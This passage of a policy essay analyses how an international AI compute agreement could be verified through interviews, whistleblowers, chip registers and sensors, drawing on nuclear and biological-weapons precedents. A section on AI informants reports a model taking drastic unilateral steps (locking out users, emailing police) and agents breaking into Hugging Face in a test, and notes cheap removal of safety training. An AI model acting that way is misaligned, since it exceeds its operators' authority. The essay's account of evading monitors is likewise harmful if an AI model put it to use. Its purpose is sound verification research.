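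Random inspections would also help conceal informants. If the verifier made 11 random visits for every one that followed a tip, a visit alone would be weak evidence of an informant. The random visits would have to include large undeclared buildings with heavy power use, or a visit to the warehouse would still stand out.

Some of the best evidence may come from intelligence agencies that refuse to reveal how they got it. Scher and colleagues mention the "third party rule", under which whoever receives shared intelligence needs the supplying agency's permission to pass it on. The verifier might then know something it could not tell the other members. It could treat such information as a lead and collect its own evidence. It should be wary of relying heavily on a source it cannot question, a mistake the Americans made with Curveball.

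The IAEA combined its own evidence with intelligence from a member state in North Korea. In 1992, its own sample analysis suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In February 1993, the United States let the agency show its board secret satellite images of a suspected nuclear waste site. The board backed a special inspection. North Korea refused it and announced in March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On April 1, the board found North Korea in noncompliance and reported it to the Security Council. Inspectors had not seen the waste site, but the board could base its finding on the agency's own samples and North Korea's open refusal.

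## What can human methods do before the technical ones are ready?

A verifier that began work under a compute agreement next month could ask questions, count chips and read records, even though it would have almost no tested equipment. The IAEA, by contrast, had laboratories, sampling kits and 35 years of practice when it confronted North Korea.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 how long states would need to design each method and put it into use. The table gives some of their estimates.

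| Method | Time needed | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower program | Under 1 year | High |
| Interviews of staff | Under 1 year | High |
| Register of chips and their owners | Under 1 year | High |
| Joint monitoring of data center gates and fences | Under 2 years | High |
| Inspectors who review code | 1–2 years | Medium |
| Sensors for power draw or network traffic | 1–3 years | High |
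| Confidential Computing that rival states can trust | 1–4 years | Medium |
| Tamper-proof monitoring processor attached to each chip | 2–5 years | Medium |
| Trusted facility for re-running declared work | 1–6 years | Medium |

"High" means that they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. The order is more reliable than the dates, because these figures are low-confidence estimates and assume that governments everywhere act as urgently as the United States did after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

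Baker and colleagues also call the methods that rely on people the "most readily available". Technical methods need a lot of hardware even once designed. One sensor per chip would mean millions of devices, since analysts expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. One sensor per rack would be easier but would mean accepting a larger margin of error. At 32 chips to a rack, a country with 1 million chips would need about 31,000 sensors. Security features built into the chips would take longer still, because new chips take more than a year to become a large share of those in use.

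Some of this equipment has reached the pilot stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-run computations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. At the startup Lucid Computing, a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring of H100 servers and publishes the failures as well as the successes. Amodo works on such systems and has an interest in promoting its own technology, but it too expects states to combine that technology with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits.

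### The first two years

These estimates suggest a rough schedule for an agreement that starts with human methods. The months are guesses, and a slow start would delay every later step.

| Period | Accuracy check | Properties check | Unreported-use check | Hidden-chips check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–3 | People | People | People | People, with sales records and satellites |
| Months 4–12 | People | People | People | People for old chips, the register for new ones |
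| Months 13–24 | People, with some re-runs if a trusted facility is ready | People | Sensors, while people investigate alarms | People for old chips, the register for new ones |
| Later | Mostly re-runs | Mostly automated tests | Sensors, while people investigate alarms | People for old chips, the register for new ones |

On the first day, each side would declare its data centers, its chips with their serial numbers, and the large jobs running on them. It would also hand over several years of sales and shipping records and account for any chips it had sold, lost or scrapped. Scher and Thiergart suggest a power draw of 1 megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s, as one possible threshold for registering a data center. Thousands of data centers worldwide exceed it, and most of them probably contain no AI chips, so many early visits would find none.

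The first interviews should be with people who know where chips went, such as sales staff at chipmakers, freight agents, purchasing managers and the electricians who wire data centers. Interviews with most researchers could wait a few weeks. The whistleblower channel would open at the same time as the first interviews. Each country's own verification office would probably do this work at first, because Baker and colleagues expect a third-party body to take longer to set up.

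Until the technical methods are ready, the verifier cannot measure what the declared chips are computing. If a limit has to hold from the first day, the surest way to enforce it would be to unplug some of the chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors can confirm this by eye, for instance if the chips are stacked on a table instead of in server racks. To check a model's properties, inspectors could watch in person as the company's researchers test it. The inspectors would have to see enough to know that it was the right model, which could expose secrets.

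Auditors would move into the largest sites in about the fourth month, when the verifier would have a register for them to check. They would count the chips, point cameras at the racks and compare each month's computing with the declared jobs. The verifier would then no longer depend only on what employees said about their own data center. Interviews would continue every quarter, with many of the questions based on discrepancies the auditors had found.

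In the second year, engineers could also rewire some data centers so that they could run models but not train large ones. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible within one to two years. Each site would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. This works because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging corrections to its weights, whereas chips that answer users' questions send out only text.

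Suppose each group of 128 H100s has an outside link that carries 10 megabits per second, enough for about 300,000 tokens of text per second. One full set of corrections for a model with 500 billion weights is about a terabyte, which would take more than nine days to send over that link, and training requires many thousands of such exchanges. One group alone would need about 62 years to reach a cap of 10^26 operations. Newer training methods exchange corrections less often or compress them, so the verifier would have to leave a wide margin. This limit suits a program that starts with people because auditors can check the cables without reading any code.

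Sensors could begin to take over the monthly accounting toward the end of the second year, starting with the racks best suited to large training runs. The auditors would watch the operator record the sensors' reference data, since a contaminated recording can hide forbidden work. For the first six months or so, the auditors should keep doing their own accounts and compare them with the sensors' results. If the sensors missed a gap that the auditors found, the verifier would learn this while it still had another method in place.

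Once the technical methods are ready, the auditors would do less arithmetic and more investigation. Cankaya notes that a technical mismatch does not show whether the cause was cheating, a faulty chip or a mistake in the checking software. The auditors would have to find out which it was. If inspectors treat every fault as a violation, false alarms will make the agreement collapse, but if they accept every excuse, a cheater can pass off violations as faults.

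### Why hidden chips are most urgent at the start

The search for hidden chips should get the most effort during the first months. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, so a verifier can track new chips from the factory. The millions of chips that companies have already sold are harder to find.

Suppose a country has bought 1 million H100s and the verifier can find only 970,000 of them. The country then buys another million chips each year, and one in a thousand of these goes missing despite the register. That adds 1,000 missing chips a year, so the number missing would take 30 years to double. Without a register, if 3 percent of new chips also went missing, the number would double in the first year.

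Hidden chips also become more useful with time, because they wear out slowly while better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result. If that amount halved every year, the 20,000 chips in the warehouse could do after two years what would have taken 80,000 at the start. The danger grows especially fast under an agreement that keeps legal projects from advancing in the meantime.

Even when technical methods are ready, a chip that escaped the first count may escape every later check, because a verifier can attach a sensor or a secure processor only to a chip it has found. Evidence of where the chip went also fades. A freight agent may remember an odd delivery from last spring but not one from four years ago, and companies throw away old shipping records.

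A government that intends to cheat would probably hide its chips before it signs. The declarations should therefore cover purchases from well before the negotiations began. An amnesty of perhaps 90 days would also help, by letting owners report forgotten or smuggled chips without a penalty. Without one, a company that found 500 unregistered chips in a storeroom might decide it was safer to keep quiet.

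### Could inspectors alone support a slowdown for years?

The AI Frontiers commentary on whole-lab inspection makes the boldest claim for human methods, arguing that joint inspections by the United States and China could alone be enough for "many years of delay" in AI development.

Skeptics argue that states will refuse monitoring that exposes their secrets, and that monitoring that protects secrets cannot yet withstand a government that physically controls the chips. Such a government might extract a chip's secret key or use a laser to change its data. On this view, an agreement would have to wait for years of research.

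A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that if both sides let inspectors see nearly everything, they need no new technology and can develop better tools during the slowdown. It expects governments to accept this rather than insist on secrecy, because the dangers are shared. An AI system that helps terrorists or causes mass unemployment would do harm across borders, whichever country built it. If the United States slowed down first and offered to accept inspections in return for the same access, China would have a strong incentive to agree.

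The most obvious objection is the loss of trade secrets. AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal them. Researchers move between companies, publish papers and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards, and governments can bribe insiders or break into networks. Any country that raced ahead would soon lose its secrets to its rival anyway.

That reply is only partly convincing. An inspector with read access could follow every project daily, while a spy might steal one in a year. The companies evidently think they still have something to protect, since Anthropic withholds its model architecture even from METR. The leading country would also give away more than it received.

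Model weights need separate treatment because a rival who copies them can run the model at once, while one who learns of a new training method still has to spend months applying it. A model with 500 billion weights fits on a single portable drive. Whole-lab inspectors could do most of their work without being able to copy the weights.

Scher and Thiergart observe that the United States might not need an international agreement, at least in the short term, if strong export controls and very strong security preserved its lead. This helps the case for inspection, because an agreement is more necessary when security is weak, and inspectors then expose less that a rival could not get anyway. Inspectors could expose more if security were strong, but a country in the lead would also have less need of an agreement.

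States could also limit the confidential information that inspectors leave with. Baker and colleagues mention volunteers who see confidential material but remain physically isolated and send out only short findings. The two sides could instead use an AI auditor and erase its memory after each inspection, if they can agree on one that both trust. Isolation might work for a small team investigating a serious suspicion, but it would be hard to find hundreds of people willing to live that way.

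### Classified sites and too few inspectors

Governments may also refuse to open military and intelligence sites. AI Frontiers argues that a country that refused inspection would struggle to protect its projects, because its rival could restrict chip supplies, sabotage suppliers or corrupt training runs through cyberattacks. Supporters of this view compare such a site to a uranium enrichment plant that bars the IAEA, and argue that the refusal justifies pressure whatever is happening inside.

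The comparison fits the United States and China poorly. Both are recognized nuclear-weapon states, and neither has to open its military nuclear facilities to the IAEA. Sabotage could slow a rival, but it would not show whether the rival was complying. It could also start the cycle of retaliation that AI Frontiers gives as a reason to make an agreement.

Scher and Thiergart suggest the more practical step of building AI data centers away from sensitive military installations and other computers. A state would then have fewer legitimate reasons to turn inspectors away. They think this could take one to two years, so an agreement would need a temporary rule for data centers that are not yet separate.

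One such rule could exempt a few declared sites from internal inspection but let auditors count every chip that enters or leaves, as inspectors watched missiles leave the factory at Votkinsk. An exempt site with 5,000 H100s would need about 19 months to reach a cap of 10^26 operations. The chip limit would have to cover all exempt sites combined, or a government could link four such sites and reach the cap in five months. Even then, the verifier would know only how much the site could compute, which may not be enough to verify an agreement that restricts military uses of AI.

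Inspectors inside known laboratories would not find a secret one, so AI Frontiers also proposes auditing chipmakers' production and sales. Finding enough inspectors is another problem. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts. Placing four resident auditors at each would take 2,000 people, while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has about 150 resident inspectors after nearly half a century. But many of those data centers hold few AI chips, and a verifier that began with the 50 most important sites would need only 200 auditors.

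Accountants and data center technicians could fill most of those posts. Whole-lab inspection also needs people who can read research code and recognize a forbidden experiment, and AI companies pay them very well. A slowdown might free some of them, since companies would need fewer researchers once the agreement banned some of their work. But a researcher who expected to return to their old employer might be a lenient inspector, and the verifier would also need inspectors who read the rival's language.

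The claim seems plausible for a simple rule, such as a cap on training at declared sites, during the first year or two. A training run that broke the cap would be large and slow, and many people would see it. It is much less certain that human methods would work for "many years", because companies would learn the inspectors' habits, chips would multiply and AI systems would do more of the work that employees can now report. Even AI Frontiers treats inspectors as a stopgap and expects the two countries to use the delay to develop more sophisticated verification.

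### The case for equipment that protects secrets

Cankaya starts from the assumption that AI Frontiers rejects. In his design, the verifier receives only hashes, and confidential data never leaves the data center, even in encrypted form. He wants to eliminate manual inspection wherever possible, partly to protect secrets and partly because the system would have to screen millions of pieces of work each day.

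Scale matters most for rules about how people use AI. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is an operator running an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. An auditor who counts the chips and totals their computing would not notice, because the chips are running the model that the company declared. To check compliance with such a rule, someone or something has to examine individual questions and answers.

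He wants the equipment to cost less than 10 percent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. At a site with 100,000 chips worth $30,000 each, 1 percent is $30 million. Four resident auditors at $500,000 a year each would take 15 years to cost that much, so auditors are cheaper if the rule is simple enough for a few people to check.

He proposes, as a design requirement, that deployment take weeks or months, not years. That timeline would apply only after engineers had built a working version and attackers had failed to break it, and the pilots still cover single racks or small test sites. Attackers could also practice in secret on a copy of the equipment. This is less of a risk with human inspectors, because a cheater cannot rehearse on an exact copy of an inspector.

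Even this design depends on people. Guards, cameras or sensors would have to monitor who enters the data center, what they touch, and whether anyone has moved a cable. Inspectors would open randomly chosen components, and the inspected party could require inspection teams to include people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. The two proposals therefore differ mainly in what inspectors may see. Whole-lab inspectors would read employees' messages and code, while Cankaya's would examine walls, cables and monitoring devices.

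An agreement could move from one arrangement to the other. Auditors who had spent a year counting chips would know the building's doors, racks and wiring, and could guard the taps once those were installed. The verifier could give up some of its access to messages and code as the equipment proved reliable. Governments might accept the first year's exposure more readily if the original agreement provided for this reduction. The inspected party would also have a reason to help install the equipment quickly.

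### From political support to a first inspection

Support for slowing AI development has so far gone further than permission to inspect it. On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the request. These tools would make an agreement possible, but the request does not itself open any company to foreign inspectors. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence also gives foreign inspectors no right to enter a data center.

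Governments could test inspections before they agree on any limit. Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. In 1974 the two countries had signed a treaty limiting the size of such tests, but they had not ratified it, largely because they disagreed about how to verify it. After the experiment they negotiated new verification rules, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

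For AI, each country could choose one commercial data center and invite a small team from the other to spend a month there. The team would count the chips, interview the staff who run them and try to reconcile the month's computing with the operator's records. The hosts could plant a few false entries to see whether the visitors found them. Both sides would learn how many inspectors the work takes and which questions the hosts refuse to answer, without either having to reveal its best model or accept a cap.

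## Could human methods alone catch a state determined to cheat?

A month of inspections at a commercial data center would show how inspectors perform when the host cooperates. But a government that planned a violation years ahead would choose the people involved carefully, watch them, and leave their workplace off every list of sites it gave the verifier.

Baker and colleagues write that any one of their six verification layers, fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself. Three of the six rely on people, which seems to imply that human methods alone could catch a state determined to cheat. But Baker and colleagues also call the effectiveness of all three unclear.

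Both statements can be true, because the first is about design. The team found a plausible countermeasure for every way of evading a layer that it could think of, which is different from measuring how often the layer would detect cheating. For the human layers, that rate depends on how loyal the cheater's staff are, which the verifier cannot test in advance. "Fully implemented" also assumes that the relevant staff visit the verifier, and a state with a secret project will try to prevent this.

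### A small team under guard

The obvious way for a state to hide cheating is to tell few people and give each of them only part of the picture. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know what they were making. Dividing up the information this way kept the secret from the American public and Germany, but not from the Soviet Union, which had informants inside the Los Alamos laboratory, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. Security officers had cleared both men, and both knew a great deal because their work required it. This method works less well against people at the center of a project, because somebody there has to know how the parts fit together.

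This should reassure a verifier only slightly. Los Alamos had thousands of staff, while a covert AI project might have a core team of 30. Fuchs and Hall also had years to act, whereas the warehouse needs five months.

The state can also watch its team, and AI is making that easier. Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) that tools for predicting crime could help a counterintelligence service predict where foreign officers will meet their sources. He also expects AI to produce a flood of disinformation and perhaps weaken the security of electronic communications, and he concludes that human sources will become "more important, not less". His argument favors in-person visits over encrypted messages, but the sources would be no easier to reach.

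Threats are harder to counter. Asylum for relatives helps only people who can get out. A government could also house the whole team at a closed site and leave their names off the staff list, so no interviewer would meet them. The verifier would then depend on a defector or on outsiders who noticed something odd.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union kept a much larger secret in roughly this way. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, making or keeping such weapons and took effect in March 1975. At about the same time, it began greatly expanding its own biological weapons program. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organization that officially made vaccines and other medical products. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later estimated that Biopreparat had more than 30,000 employees at its height and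 that the program as a whole had about 60,000. They worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases at dozens of sites.

The secret nearly came out in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Emigrants' accounts reached the West within months, and the United States demanded an explanation. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Some American scientists found this plausible, and nobody could go and check, because the convention had no inspectors.

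Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, was the first senior insider to talk. He defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect. He told British officials that the program was far larger than Western intelligence had thought, and that its scientists had developed plague bacteria that resisted antibiotics. The British and American governments confronted Soviet leaders in private. In January 1991, a joint team of their experts visited four of the sites.

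The visitors saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine research, including a chamber for testing explosive devices. At a virus laboratory in Siberia, a staff member let slip that they were working with smallpox, which senior officials then denied. The team left convinced that the Soviet Union had an offensive program. But the hosts had cleaned up before the visit and had an innocent explanation for nearly everything, and the Soviet government continued to deny the program.

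Alibek had helped organize that deception. In December 1991, he joined a Soviet team that inspected American sites in return. He wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), that he had believed the Americans were running a secret program too, and that the visit convinced him they were not. He resigned, moved to the United States in 1992, and told American officials about the program he had helped run. That year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the program had existed, 17 years after the convention took effect. Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

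The case is evidence against the view that large secrets expose themselves. If the program had 30,000 people on average, one decisive insider in 14 and a half years is a rate of about 2.3 per million people per year, roughly half the lowest leak rate in Grimes's study. At the same rate, the expected wait for an insider like Pasechnik in a project with 300 people would be more than 1,000 years.

However, the Soviet Union kept its secret when there was no verifier to hide it from. Employees had no safe channel for reporting and few chances to travel, and the convention had created no body to receive their reports. A compute agreement with regular interviews and a staffed office abroad should be more likely to expose cheating, though nobody knows by how much. Alibek's account also suggests that mutual inspection can remove an excuse for cheating. Scientists who believe the other side is cheating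 can use that belief to justify continuing to cheat themselves, and a visit to the other side's laboratories can take that justification away.

The 1991 visits are less encouraging. A defector had told the experts where to look, but they still came home with only strong suspicions, not proof that Moscow would have to accept.

### When AI systems replace the staff

Scher reports that leading AI companies are trying to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers. People still mattered in 2026, but he expects them to matter substantially less within several years. By the time an agreement takes effect, AI systems might do much or all of the research. A covert project would then need a copy of a capable model instead of experts, though it would still need chips.

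Outsiders can't easily judge how far this has gone, because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's assessment. But running a cluster already takes less human effort than its size suggests. Meta's technical report on Llama 3 (2024) covers 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, with 419 unplanned interruptions. Only three required significant manual work, and software handled the rest. Somebody still had to replace broken parts, but that requires no knowledge of the model.

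If a covert project employs 300 researchers and 100 builders, electricians and maintenance workers, and each person has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87 percent. If AI systems replace all but ten of the researchers, that chance falls to 42 percent. Nearly all of it comes from the people who build and maintain the site, because the ten researchers alone would provide only a 5 percent chance. Automation would therefore make construction firms, power companies and parts suppliers even more important to the verifier.

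Even if AI systems can do all the engineering, Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved, such as the organization's leaders and those who oversee AI systems in use. An agreement could keep more witnesses in place by requiring human oversight of large deployments, but a covert project would ignore that requirement.

Scher's remedy is to prevent anyone from building AI systems that can do AI research. An agreement might, for example, limit computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of research skill. But evaluators cannot yet prove that a model lacks an ability, and models that can do AI research may exist before anyone signs. A state's hackers could probably steal one too, and Scher doubts that company security would stop them.

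Automation does help the verifier in one respect. Few people would accept an inspector reading every message a researcher wrote, but Scher notes that close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections. On declared chips, the verifier could screen everything users ask a model to do. A covert project would then find it hard to use the best legal models for its research and would have to run its own on hidden chips.

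Scher also proposes that outside testers look for models that improve faster than the permitted research and computing can explain. An unexplained jump would suggest somebody had broken the rules. This check works only if the developer gives the testers the model, so a government could avoid it by keeping its best system secret.

### Could AI systems report violations?

If AI systems replace engineers, fewer people might be in a position to report a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest in a footnote that developers might need to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report any they notice. A cheater could remove this behavior or never train it in. But the people who did so would know about the violation, and one of them might report it.

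A state might need very few people to remove an AI model's tendency to report violations. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Removing a tendency to report from a more advanced model might be harder, but a small team of specialists could probably still do it, and a state determined to cheat can find enough loyal ones.

An AI model also has access only to the information its operator allows. A human engineer can walk past the loading dock or hear a rumor over lunch, but an AI system in a sealed cluster might receive a forged approval for its training run and have no independent way to check it. Even if it detected a violation, it would need to reach the verifier through a connection the operator controls.

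Using more copies of the same model hardly helps, because they have all had the same training, whereas engineers differ in their opinions of their employer. A forged document that deceives one copy will probably deceive them all. An estimate of how likely somebody is to talk should therefore count all the copies as little more than one witness.

Some AI models have acted as informants in tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) reports that when the model came across serious wrongdoing and had been told to act boldly, it often took drastic steps, such as locking users out of computer systems or emailing journalists and the police. Anthropic warned that this could go wrong if someone gave the model incomplete or misleading information. A rival could exploit this to produce false accusations.

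It would also be odd for states that fear losing control of AI to have developers train AI systems to work against their operators. Governments may not want more such behavior after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

A more limited version seems safer. At declared sites, an approved model could send a fixed message to a device the verifier owns whenever someone gave it a forbidden task, and everyone at the site would know it did this. This would be monitoring software, which the verifier could test with planted violations. It would be useful for declared chips but would not help with undeclared chips in the warehouse.

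### Smaller sites have fewer witnesses

A covert project could also use smaller sites. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten examine how hard data centers of different sizes are to find, and conclude that the search for hidden chips is the first part of an agreement to fail as sites get smaller. The table combines their figures with how long one such site would take to reach two possible caps if its chips ran at 40 percent of an H100's top speed. The higher cap, 10^26 operations, is the one used so far. The lower one, 10^24, is the limit in the draft treaty on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues.

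| H100-equivalents at the site | Power draw | Cooling equipment visible from outside | Data centers worldwide with at least that power | Time to 10^26 operations | Time to 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual on a building this small | 335 to 1,325 | 9.5 months | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hotel or hospital | Between the figures above and below | 8 years | 1 month |
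| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | 10,000 to 30,000 | 79 years | 9.5 months |

Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data center from other buildings in a satellite image. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of them on a building that small would stand out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated classifier that recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

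Electricity records have the same weakness. A power company can see a constant load of 10 megawatts, although a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine can look similar. A load of 0.1 megawatts could belong to any of millions of ordinary businesses. A state hiding a site can also generate its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents are possible, though one at the top of that range would be hard to conceal.

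Human sources don't depend on spotting cooling towers, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that they also become less effective at small sites, which employ fewer people and attract less attention. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful and expect whistleblower programs to be useful even if a cheater splits the work among many small clusters.

The chance of catching a cheating state through human methods alone depends on whether the state needs many small sites or just one. Suppose a government hides 20,000 chips in one warehouse with 60 staff, each with a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it. The verifier has a 26 percent chance of hearing from at least one of them. If the government spreads the chips over 20 sites with ten staff each, 200 people could report it, and the chance rises to 63 percent. But a technician who looks after one container may be less suspicious than one who looks after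 a hall full of servers. If each of the 200 has only a 0.15 percent chance of reporting, the verifier's chance falls back to 26 percent.

A single small site is a much bigger problem. A container of 100 chips would need 79 years to exceed a cap of 10^26 operations, so nobody would use one to cheat. It could exceed the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 in less than ten months, and perhaps five people would need to know about it. Better training methods would also make small sites more useful for cheating, whatever the cap. If they halved the computing needed every year, about 160 chips could do after seven years what takes 20,000 today. Neither satellites nor informants seem likely to detect a project of that size, so an agreement would have to catch the chips before they reach the site.

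### How much could a state hide?

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay the creation of superintelligence until 2040. The authors call it a recommendation, not a prediction. Because the scenario assumes that each side will cheat if it can, the authors had to estimate how much computing power a state could hide.

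Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) predicts that the two governments will find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most chips are in data centers too large to conceal, and manufacturers' customer records should lead to the rest. A podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox estimates that about 99 percent of AI computing is in large data centers that states could declare.

In the group's own analysis, if China began diverting chips a year before the deal and both countries acted competently, China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States clear evidence of cheating. This is an 80 percent interval, so the group sees a one in five chance that the true figure lies outside it. The missing 1.5 percent in Alexander's account is just above the top of this range, which makes it closer to a bad case than to a central estimate.

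One branch of the scenario follows a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. The project has 25 times the computing power of the warehouse and would reach a cap of 10^26 operations in six days.

Plan A nevertheless treats the risk of undetected cheating as fairly tolerable. Its agreement is meant to stop a covert project from overtaking the legal ones, which have hundreds of times as much computing power and share their research openly, so it does not need to prevent every large training run. In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone writing as one of the authors estimated that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading laboratories had before the deal. The commenter put the chance that it would match top human experts undetected before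 2040 at around 10 percent, and the chance that the deal itself would collapse or badly decay by then at about 50 percent.

A covert project can fail because somebody exposes it or because it has too few chips. The 10 percent estimate combines the two, so it does not show how well human sources would work. In the scenario, the two countries eventually become very confident that no covert project exists, partly because of better lie detectors. The authors think a project of this size would very likely be discovered even without them, but they are less sure of this. They also say that members of their team had different intuitions about covert projects and that considerable uncertainty remains.

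Outsiders have so far achieved much less than 98.5 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate the data centers that hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the unexplained remainder to about a million chips, or 5 percent. But Epoch AI looked only for large sites and could not demand sales records or send inspectors. Governments that had signed an agreement could do both, so 98.5 percent may be achievable, though that forecast assumes they do their job well.

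Another objection, from a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, is that China might sign the deal and cheat even if its covert project had less than a 10 percent chance of success, because the deal would slow America down. But China would get that benefit if it complied, too. Cheating would add a small chance of winning and a larger chance of getting caught, after which America would speed up again.

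### Combining human and technical methods

No verifier with working sensors would choose to rely on people alone. Suppose human methods catch 60 percent of violations and technical methods catch 70 percent. If the two are independent, 12 percent of violations escape both (0.4 × 0.3), so together they catch 88 percent.

The human and technical methods will not be fully independent. Suppose that in a fifth of cases a single cause defeats both. The site might be missing from the chip register and its workers from the staff list, or the government might expel the inspectors and disconnect the sensors on the same day. If the combined methods catch 88 percent of violations in the other four-fifths of cases, they catch about 70 percent overall, which is no better than the technical methods seemed to do on their own.

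The combined rate depends on whether the tests that produced the original rates included the bad fifth of cases. If they did, each method would have to do better than its average in the remaining cases, and together the methods would catch about 78 percent.

| Assumption | Human methods | Technical methods | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 70% | 88% |
| One cause defeats both in a fifth of cases, and the original rates left those cases out | 48% | 56% | 70% |
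| One cause defeats both in a fifth of cases, and the original rates included them | 60% | 70% | 78% |

The rates are invented, but they allow a useful comparison. In the middle row, adding a third method that also catches 70 percent would raise the total from 70 to 77 percent, while halving the share of cases in which one cause defeats every method, from a fifth to a tenth, would raise it to 79 percent. The verifier may therefore gain more from a second source for its staff list than from another kind of sensor. For the same reason, the people who compile the chip register should not also compile the list of interviewees.

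Human and technical methods can also strengthen each other, because anyone who helps to fool a sensor might report it. Suppose tampering would cut the technical methods' chance of success from 70 to 20 percent but would involve 15 more people, each with a 2 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is then 26 percent.

If the verifier had only sensors, and the 15 had nobody to report to, tampering would lower the chance of detection from 70 to 20 percent. If the verifier also used human methods, and all these chances were independent, tampering would lower it from 88 to 76 percent. Tampering would still help the cheater, but much less, and it would stop helping if it took about 50 people instead of 15. A cheater would therefore look for a trick that one or two trusted engineers could carry out alone. The verifier can make such tricks harder to find by having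 different teams maintain the sensors, cameras and door locks.
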